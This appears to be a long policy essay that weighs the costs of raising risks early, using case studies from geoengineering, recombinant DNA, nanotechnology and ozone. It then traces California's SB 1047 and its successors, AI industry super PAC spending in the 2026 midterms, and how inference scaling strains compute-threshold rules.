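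Today's prediction markets differ somewhat from what Hanson wanted. He told the Cato Institute that traders pay for them and therefore choose the topics, whereas he wants people who need a forecast to subsidise a market on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column by a long-standing advocate of prediction markets, put sports at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and admitted that cheap, accurate forecasts of world events had not changed society much.

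POGO still cites the 2003 scandal as a precedent for banning all contracts on military matters, and asks why Congress, having rejected a small market in war, should accept a large one. Critics also have better evidence now. In April 2026 prosecutors charged a US special forces soldier with using secret information to bet on the overthrow of Venezuela's president, an operation he had allegedly helped to plan.

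The scandal seems to have delayed government forecasting markets by about eight years, after which a modified version received funding. Governments still rarely use these markets, but Hanson blames the general difficulty of changing how institutions make decisions, which would have existed without the scandal. In the simple model of when to go public, this suggests that r, the chance a discredited idea still has, can be well above zero if its supporters have time to wait and are willing to change it. People who expect dangerous AI within five years would not have time for an eight-year delay.

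### Harvard's stratospheric experiment

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. The Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), in which they would release a kilogram or two of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. The quantity was far too small to affect the climate, and most opponents worried about what the experiment might lead to.

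The researchers were open about their plans from an early stage and published them in a peer-reviewed journal. The Harvard Crimson dates the idea to about ten years before the project was abandoned in 2024. In 2019 Harvard set up an external committee to advise on the project (Shaw and Stock, *An Update on SCoPEx*). By then the experiment already had determined critics, including ETC Group (2024), a campaign organisation that opposes several new technologies and says it had fought SCoPEx since 2015.

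The crisis came before the team had released any particles. The researchers planned a 2021 flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test only the balloon and its equipment. In February the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking for the flight to be cancelled, and complained that nobody had consulted them. The Swedish Space Corporation called it off. Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024) counts the cancellation among the opponents' victories. After years of publicity, the researchers had still not spoken to the people who lived near the launch site, which suggests that publishing a plan early does not replace consulting the people it affects.

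SCoPEx never flew. The team told its advisers in late 2023 that it intended to suspend the project, according to the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024), and Harvard announced its end on 18 March 2024. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributed the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. Keith had also left for the University of Chicago, and The Verge repeated a report in *Nature* that the project struggled with media attention and with its own committee's calls for formal public engagement. Keutsch did not explain the decision in detail.

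Only part of this seems to have been backlash in the narrow sense. ETC Group and its allies had campaigned against geoengineering experiments since before SCoPEx existed, so the project only gave them a target, which fits Green-Lowe's view that a bill mostly reveals existing opponents. The Saami Council had little reason to take up the subject until somebody proposed to launch a balloon from Kiruna, which fits Leicht's view that a bill creates new ones. In this case the new opponents probably mattered more, since a Swedish company could ignore a foreign campaign group more easily than people in its own region.

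Secrecy might not have worked any better. In April 2024 researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study another way of reflecting sunlight. They had kept the plans largely out of public view. The city halted the work within weeks, and in June the council voted not to let it resume. The organisers also had to explain why they had told so few people.

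Supporters of SCoPEx think it still did some good. Gernot Wagner, who helped run Harvard's geoengineering programme, told Temple (2024), in *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*, that it had made the subject easier for younger researchers to enter, and warned that when responsible researchers hold back, they leave room for irresponsible ones. His former role is a reason to treat his view with caution, but geoengineering research did continue, and in May 2025 a British government agency announced funding for several small outdoor experiments.

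Members of the advisory committee argue in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) that standard or central rules, set up in advance, can reduce tensions over such research. Harvard had to invent a review process while defending the experiment under review, so critics could attack both the process and the experiment.

The same history is a success for ETC Group, which began campaigning years before the first planned flight and got what it wanted. AI safety advocates who want to stop a dangerous experiment could take SCoPEx as a reason to speak early.

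### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how a colleague telephoned him to object and the argument spread through the profession. It led to the 1974 moratorium and to the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where about 150 molecular biologists agreed to resume work under restrictions, although nobody had yet shown that the research had harmed anyone. The conference report recommended matching the physical and biological containment of each experiment to its hypothetical risk, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

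In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, was unusually frank about their faults in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. He thought they clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* could start an epidemic.

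Revising the guidelines took much longer than six months. NIH had promised to revise them often but had set no procedure for doing so. Its advisory committee began work on a new version in January 1977 and delivered a complete rewrite in September. Two days of hearings followed in December, and after those came further meetings about viruses and plant diseases, a review by the health secretary's staff, another public hearing and 170 letters. The new guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. Fredrickson describes the old ones as "practically frozen" for the two and a half years before that.

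Meanwhile, the scientists' candour had alarmed others. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, cities including Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings, and opponents sued NIH twice. Fredrickson later wrote that the scientists had put their freedom at risk by voluntarily restricting themselves.

The lock-in was temporary. The 1979 guidelines exempted many experiments and allowed for regular changes, including the eventual removal of rules that were no longer needed. NIH revised them about every three months. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the advisory committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that little oversight remained by about 1982, and that local institutions had taken over what was left. He estimates that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most. As a committee member he was not neutral, but Fredrickson's dates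 are consistent with his estimate.

Revision was possible mainly because the rules were not a law. NIH could enforce them because laboratories that ignored them risked losing their grants, and it could change them without asking Congress. If one of the 12 bills had passed, every correction might have needed another vote. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and legislators gradually lost interest in 1977 and 1978.

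Researchers also learned about the danger fairly quickly and cheaply. In June 1977, a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, brought together old and new evidence about the bacteria. But Fredrickson complains in his memoir that the original restrictions made it harder to find out how risky the experiments were. An early rule can therefore delay the evidence that would justify changing it, unless it allows the necessary tests.

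Another reason was that critics eventually had no complaints left about procedure. In late 1978 the health secretary added more members of the public to the advisory committee, which had consisted mostly of scientists. Fredrickson found the extra consultation tiresome but acknowledged that afterwards even the fiercest critic could not claim that NIH had ignored the public.

The DNA guidelines are a limited precedent for AI. The people who had to follow them wanted looser ones, had great prestige and in some cases had helped to write the originals. By 1981 some of the organisers of Asilomar wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary. Because all that pressure was for looser rules, the case is good evidence that governments can relax an early rule that proves too strict. It is much weaker evidence that they can tighten one that proves too lenient, which was Wisor's fear about the Illinois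 audits. AI companies also rarely depend on government grants, so an agency that wanted to regulate them without a statute would need another means of enforcement.

### Self-replicating nanotechnology

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about building things atom by atom with microscopic machines. It warned that if such machines could copy themselves from ordinary matter, they might escape and consume the living world, turning it into "grey goo". This warning became more famous than the rest of the book. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the danger to a much larger audience with an essay in *Wired* that urged scientists to give up some lines of research.

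The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, preferred setting rules for the technology to abstaining from it. It published guidelines in June 2000, after a workshop in California the previous year. Their central principle was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines were voluntary, and no laboratory was close to building anything they covered.

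ETC Group, which later opposed SCoPEx, went further and by January 2003 was calling for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials until somebody had studied their effects on health. It was worried about self-replicating machines, but also about the nanoparticles in products that companies were already selling, such as sunscreens. That spring, newspapers reported that Prince Charles was concerned about grey goo, and the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate.

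Their July 2004 report concluded that self-replicating machines were too remote to need regulation and recommended more attention to nanoparticles. The US Congress also showed little concern. A December 2003 law listed self-replicating machines among the subjects for experts to study, but it also authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. Drexler himself argued in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix that atom-by-atom manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, and nobody has built such a machine in the more than twenty years since.

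The guidelines were therefore wasted in that they never had anything to govern, but a workshop and a few pages of text cost little, and no company had to change its behaviour. They were an if-then rule, which applies only once a stated capability exists and so imposes little burden if the capability never arrives. The moratorium would have cost far more, because it would have stopped products that companies were already making.

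The warnings probably damaged Drexler's reputation more than anybody's budget. In a published exchange in December 2003, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley told him that his machines were impossible and that he was frightening children. Most of the federal money went to chemistry and materials science rather than to the kind of manufacturing Drexler had proposed. Smalley also had technical objections, so the grey goo warnings don't fully explain Drexler's loss of standing, but they made his other ideas easier to dismiss. The episode is partly a case of discredit, and it is awkward for AI safety advocates because Drexler was an expert raising a hypothetical danger in his own field.

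Some of the attention to grey goo may have been useful. Regulators eventually dealt with the more mundane risks, and a 2009 European Union law required cosmetics companies to label nanoparticles in their products. But it is hard to say whether the scare helped, because toxicologists were already studying the particles before newspapers took an interest.

### Early ideas that prospered

The history of the DNA guidelines is evidence against the claim that early rules can never be undone, and Kiruna is evidence against the claim that openness prevents opposition. The four histories also show that the costs tend to occur together. Asilomar produced a backlash and a rule that was hard to change, and concern about grey goo wasted some effort and harmed a reputation.

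These cases cannot show how often such costs occur, because each was chosen to illustrate a particular cost. They also differ greatly from AI. Biotechnology had hardly any companies to defend it in 1975, and a balloon experiment involves no military rivalry.

The more serious gap is that there is no comparison group of ideas that surfaced early and did well. One candidate is the campaign against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light, and they soon called for a ban. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from the gases, and manufacturers said the case was unproven. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years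 later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased the chemicals out.

Molina and Rowland promoted their idea very early by the standards of this section. If the measurements had turned out differently, they might have been discredited, and the ban on spray cans might now look like wasted effort. Instead, the idea was already familiar and partly tested when the ozone hole made it urgent. A collection of four cases like theirs would make early promotion look wise, but it would be no more reliable as evidence than a collection of four failures.

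A fair test would need a sample that includes the failures, as Burstein's sample of bills did. It might cover every public call to restrict a new technology between 1970 and 2000. Researchers would have to decide what counts as early without looking at the result, because people seldom describe a warning as premature once it has come true.

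## California's safety bill and the opposition it met

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published his first AI safety bill, SB 294, on 13 September 2023, when California's legislature was about to finish for the year. He did not expect to pass it, but wanted comments over the winter. The bill only stated what lawmakers intended to do later and listed subjects a law might cover, such as safety tests for the most advanced models, protection against theft, liability for careless developers, and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

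SB 294 was closer to what Kingdon calls softening up than to a public campaign. It threatened nobody's interests, and few people outside the field noticed it. Serious opposition began with its successor.

### SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and he later limited it to those that also cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, they would have to assess whether it could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. They would also have to report safety incidents within 72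 hours, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and let employees report dangers without punishment. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to check who their customers were.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. People with less money at stake also opposed it, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared it would harm academic research and open-source software, and Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress. Several opponents argued that Congress should make any such rules. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and Elon Musk eventually did too.

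In August 2024 Wiener accepted a set of amendments, many of them requested by Anthropic. The amendments dropped a proposed state agency to supervise developers and the threat of perjury charges for false statements. In most cases, the attorney general could no longer sue before harm occurred. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Pelosi came out against the bill the day after the amendments. Anthropic later told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same week to oppose it.

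Both chambers passed the bill comfortably, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected to the bill's design, saying it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. In the terms used earlier, he thought the bill was too early for the technology but not for the problem. He was also under heavy pressure from an industry based in his state, so he may have had other reasons he did not state.

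### What came back

Newsom asked Li and two other academics, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead an expert group on rules for frontier models. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders verify those claims, that companies report incidents and that the law protect whistleblowers. The report did not endorse a particular bill, but several of its ideas had been in SB 1047, and Li had been one of that bill's best-known critics.

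Wiener had already introduced SB 53, which at first contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute. In July 2025 he added disclosure requirements that followed the experts' recommendations. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Trade associations still objected, and OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European commitments, but no one mounted a campaign like the previous summer's. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

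New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores, in June 2025. The bill banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. She signed it in December, after legislators agreed to remove the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90 percent and bring most of the text close to the law California had enacted. According to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, the law requires developers to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards.

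| Duty | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
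| Customer checks by computing providers | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences |

Lawmakers kept the disclosure duties and dropped those that could stop a release. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it for ignoring that framework, but the developer decides what it contains. SB 53's fines are also significantly lower. Under SB 1047, the first fine for a model that cost $100 million to train could have been up to about $10 million, and the amount would have grown as training became more expensive.

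California's governor had already vetoed one bill that would have required audits. A draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but Wiener dropped the requirement before the final vote. Illinois then made annual audits law through SB 315 in July 2026, over TechNet's objections and less than two years after the California veto. The audits hold developers only to their own frameworks, so this requirement, too, is milder than it sounds.

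Leicht had predicted after the veto that the opponents of SB 1047 would be more effective next time. The results in the states were mixed. The bill closest to SB 1047 was the version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed, and the industry again got rid of the strictest duty, this time without a veto. But it failed to stop disclosure laws in two states and audits in a third. These bills are a weak test of the prediction, since Wiener had left the most contentious duties out of SB 53 from the start, which gave opponents less reason to fight it.

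### The attempt to overrule the states

The industry and its allies also turned to Congress, which could override every state's AI laws with a single federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators rewrote the ban so that states that did not comply would lose some federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

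Fear of AI catastrophe had little to do with that vote. Republican governors objected to losing their powers, attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep consumer laws, and child-safety groups wanted rules on chatbots. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the final push against the ban, wanted to protect a state law that stops companies from imitating musicians' voices. Advocates of SB 53 and RAISE benefited from a coalition they could not have built alone.

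President Trump tried again on 11 December 2025 with an executive order. He told the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, asked the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold part of the broadband money from states whose laws were listed. An executive order can't repeal a state law. As his example of a bad law, he gave Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by automated systems. A leaked draft had also criticized SB 53, but the final text did not mention it.

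In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's* reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit arm of the industry's new election network, urged Congress to adopt the framework. Congress had not done so by the midterm elections. The opposition of 2025 and 2026 was therefore far more ambitious than the campaign against SB 1047, which had aimed only to stop a single bill, but it was no more successful.

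### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs for the AI industry, launched in August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were putting in $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties. The network wanted a single national framework for AI in place of state laws.

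Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and scare other politicians out of opposing the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), it also copied Fairshake's practice of advertising on subjects voters already cared about, even if that meant leaving out AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes an early ad that praised a Texas Republican as a Trump conservative and whose only mention of technology was "American technology investment".

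In response, former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up Public First to support candidates who wanted stricter rules. Anthropic promised $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit in February 2026. The political fight over AI safety had become partly a fight between two AI companies. This would have been hard to predict from who supported and opposed SB 1047, since Anthropic was at most a lukewarm supporter of that bill.

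The networks' main battle was over Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. An early attack ad said laws like RAISE would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Later ads focused on his past work for Palantir, a data-analysis company. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, the only candidate it opposed in the whole campaign.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026, with 35% to the winner's 39% when most of the votes had been counted. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives several reasons not to credit the industry with the result. The winner, Micah Lasher, was a protégé of the retiring congressman, had the governor's endorsement and received at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg. Bores's chances on a prediction market rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before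 the vote. The attacks may have helped him by making him famous. They also brought in more than $19 million in spending on his behalf from super PACs that favoured AI safety rules.

That spending is also awkward for the safety side, whose candidate lost even though more than twice as much AI money was spent supporting him as opposing him. Lasher disowned both networks in his victory speech, while supporting a national halt to data centre construction. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call any of the networks' strategies a complete success or failure.

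NDTV Profit reported that Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and that Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. These are signs of backlash in the narrow sense, and this time the industry's campaign provoked it.

### How much the two networks spent

News reports in November said Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, which suggests that Public First, the side wanting stricter rules, had spent more. Filings with the Federal Election Commission suggest the opposite. They list "independent expenditures", the money a committee spends to support or oppose a named federal candidate.

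Transformer's *Think Big*, a page of a tracker built from these filings, reports that Leading the Future's Democratic arm had spent $18.79 million by 1 December. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $16.3 million for the Republican arm, American Mission, and Transformer's *Building the Future* lists $2.51 million for a late addition to the network, which brings the total to $37.6 million. The total for Public First is about $26.4 million, with $18.49 million listed in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and $7.88 million in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*.

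| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in news reports | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Independent expenditures in federal filings | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Part of that spent on Bores | $8.2 million, against | $15.0 million, for |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

Some of the $16 million gap for Leading the Future is easy to explain. By mid-October Think Big had spent $23.09 million, at least $4.3 million more than it spent on candidates. The network's lead committee makes no independent expenditures, but Transformer's *Leading the Future* shows that it had spent $24.39 million by the end of March, including $20 million sent to its two affiliates. The other $4.4 million would have paid for costs such as staff and consultants. These items bring the total to roughly $46 million. Later overheads and American Mission's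 running costs could plausibly account for the rest. The network also spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, which federal candidate totals exclude.

Adding up the committees' total spending gives too high a figure because the transfers are counted twice, once when the lead committee sends the money and again when the affiliate spends it. In its first filing, for the last months of 2025, Leading the Future reported $11.0 million in disbursements, including $10 million in transfers.

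The gap for Public First is much larger, about $37 million, and harder to explain. The $63 million is the group's own figure. According to Scripps News, its affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. A nonprofit of this type can pay for policy advertisements that don't ask people to vote for a candidate, and it does not have to name its donors. *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch article, says that Public First also passed $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Outsiders can check only the $26 million in the super PACs' filings, which is less than half of what the group says it spent, so the $63 million is best read as a claim about the whole organisation.

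Fundraising claims need the same caution. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but NOTUS reported that the lead committee's filing showed $50.3 million.

Published spending totals for a single race can differ and still be correct, because committees report late-campaign spending within a day or two and the total depends on when someone checked. Figures for what Leading the Future's committees spent on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, include $4.1 million, $4.8 million and $5.2 million.

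Most of the money went to primaries. The Intercept counted $50.7 million in primary spending by the two networks and found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). That total matches the sum of TechCrunch's $27.4 million for Leading the Future's primaries and the $23.3 million that Citation Needed's *Public First* listed for the other network in October.

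### The elections of November 2026

On 3 November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit published the count. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway, so its success rate of 85%, against Public First's 59%, overstates the industry's victory. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED, says that most of its candidates in competitive races lost. Graham, the most expensive of them, lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years before.

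Public First took more risks, and well over half of its recorded spending went to a single candidate who lost. Its successes included Wiener, who won the San Francisco seat that Pelosi was vacating, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's AI law. Sponsoring an early AI bill evidently did not end either man's career, though both had other advantages, including years in state politics and a very good year for Democrats.

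The winners also did not always share the views of the network that had paid for their advertisements. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, endorsed state AI rules after Leading the Future had supported him. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on, mattered far more to voters than SB 1047 or its successors. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* splits this into 23% "crucial" and 33% "major", but describes the question as about data centres alone. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers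 Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, 21 of them in Ohio.

The 56% is easy to overinterpret, because voters could call any number of issues a major factor. When pollsters made people choose among issues, hardly anyone chose AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation, cites an October poll in which fewer than 1% named AI and data centres as the most important issue, and a Gallup survey in which they ranked tenth of eleven. Most voters disliked the industry, but very few voted mainly for that reason.

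This dislike could still help a candidate, as the Ohio race shows. Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake helped defeat in 2024, won back a Senate seat partly by attacking his opponent over tax breaks for data centres. Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas after a similar campaign. But in Cato's figures, the share of voters who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor hardly varies between states, at 55% in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. If local fights over construction had driven the answers, one might expect Ohio to stand out.

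People's reasons for opposing data centres were mostly local and practical. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed construction near them. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers, the answer closest to the concerns behind SB 1047. Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, but the survey can't show whether the opposition or the voting plans came first.

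The effect of fears about jobs is harder to measure. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres had come to symbolise the fear of being replaced by AI. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC poll said that AI would do society more harm than good, but they could have been thinking of jobs, children, hacking or extinction. Bores had proposed taxing AI companies and paying the money to displaced workers, and Lasher had proposed wage insurance, so their primary did not test the issue either. Fears about job losses probably added to the general mood, but none of these polls separates their effect from that of other concerns.

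The election was therefore good for advocates of AI safety laws, but it showed little about what voters thought of their proposals. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats promised subpoenas and protection for workers. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, replied that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Most bills need those votes, so a lobby can still block a law after losing an election.

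### Did the bill create its opponents?

Some evidence suggests that SB 1047 created the later opposition, in which case the campaign for the bill did lasting harm. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI fought the bill in 2024, and the firm's founders and OpenAI's president then financed the Leading the Future network. The only person the network declared an enemy was the sponsor of a law descended from SB 1047. Its first complaint about him was the patchwork of state rules, an argument opponents had already used against Wiener.

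But Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $75 million of the $75.5 million that the network's lead committee had raised by the end of March 2026. They were not the academics and small companies Leicht had worried about, and their ties to one another did not depend on SB 1047. Li, the most prominent academic opponent, later helped design the compromise. The 2024 coalition seems to have mattered for the veto but much less afterwards.

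Commercial stakes better explain the political spending. AI companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2026, and OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta announced $65 million for its own super PACs in state races, separate from Leading the Future. The cryptocurrency industry had already built the same kind of network without an AI bill to provoke it, and spent $166 million in 2026. These facts fit well with Green-Lowe's view that most opponents would have fought any serious bill.

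Investors had plenty to lose in 2023 but set up no AI super PAC, so commercial stakes alone don't explain the timing. By the summer of 2025 they had seen Fairshake succeed and the Senate reject the moratorium, and they faced many more state proposals. Cato counts more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the last two state legislative sessions, most of which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. SB 1047 was an early and alarming one because it needed only the governor's signature to become law, and it probably made investors take the states more seriously. Without it, Colorado's law and the bills that followed might have had the same effect a few months later.

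The idea that SB 1047 prepared the way for its successors has the most direct evidence. The same senator wrote SB 53, several duties survived in recognisable form, and the expert group that gave disclosure rules credibility existed only because of the veto. Wiener and his staff had also spent a year learning which clauses drew the most opposition. Yet some of this might have happened anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI had published voluntary safety frameworks in 2023, before SB 1047 existed, and the European Union was working on similar requirements for 2025. A state could have turned those voluntary commitments into law without first losing a fight over liability.

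Under the simple model of when to go public, the verdict on SB 1047 depends on what its supporters wanted. If they wanted companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents, the early attempt delayed them by a year and may have helped. If they wanted a state to have the power to keep a dangerous model off the market, no state had passed such a law by December 2026, and New York's governor had turned down the best chance at one. Leicht's warning fits the second aim better, but the record does not show whether legislators would have accepted that power more readily if nobody had asked for it in 2024.

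## Early AI rules that the technology overtook

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, legislators might soon have had to rewrite it, because developers began building their best models differently within months of the veto. Critics of early regulation doubt that legislators make such revisions. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) argued that interest groups and legislators with reputations to protect make laws very hard to change, so hasty rules could leave states regulating outdated technology. The article did not name an AI safety law that had led to this. By late 2026, several early rules were old enough to check whether it had happened.

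### How a compute threshold works

A developer trains a language model by feeding it text in small pieces, called tokens, and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A compute threshold is a set number of these operations, and developers whose models exceed it have extra duties.

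| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents |
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits, no unreasonably risky release |

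Legislators liked training compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It had also predicted performance fairly well, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). Large training runs are also hard to hide because only a few companies make the chips. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts many criticisms of compute thresholds but defends them as an easy, imperfect way to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

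A fixed threshold for training compute can fail in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more companies pass it, including some that pose little danger. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less training, so some very capable models stay below it.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers, to teach the model to reason through problems at length. If this adds 10% to the computation, the total is 6.6 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold.

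But the model may now write 50,000 tokens of reasoning before answering a hard question, up from 500. Suppose this hundredfold increase in inference, the computation a model uses to answer, improves its answers as much as ten times more training would have. The model would then match one trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that reached that level through training alone would have to follow the EU's rules on systemic risk, but the company that used longer reasoning would not. The tenfold figure is invented, and real figures vary with the task.

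Reinforcement learning is a form of training, so a law can count its compute toward a training threshold. The threshold can still miss a model when a small amount of reinforcement learning produces a large gain in capability, though this would happen less often if developers used as much compute for it as for the earlier training. Inference is a larger gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing thresholds and found none that attached a duty to inference compute.

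The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), sees a limit to this kind of escape. With many techniques, extra computation stops helping after a point, so someone who gave 100,000 times the usual computation to a model like GPT-4 might waste most of it. Getting past that point takes skilled researchers and time. The gap therefore matters most for strong research teams with modest budgets.

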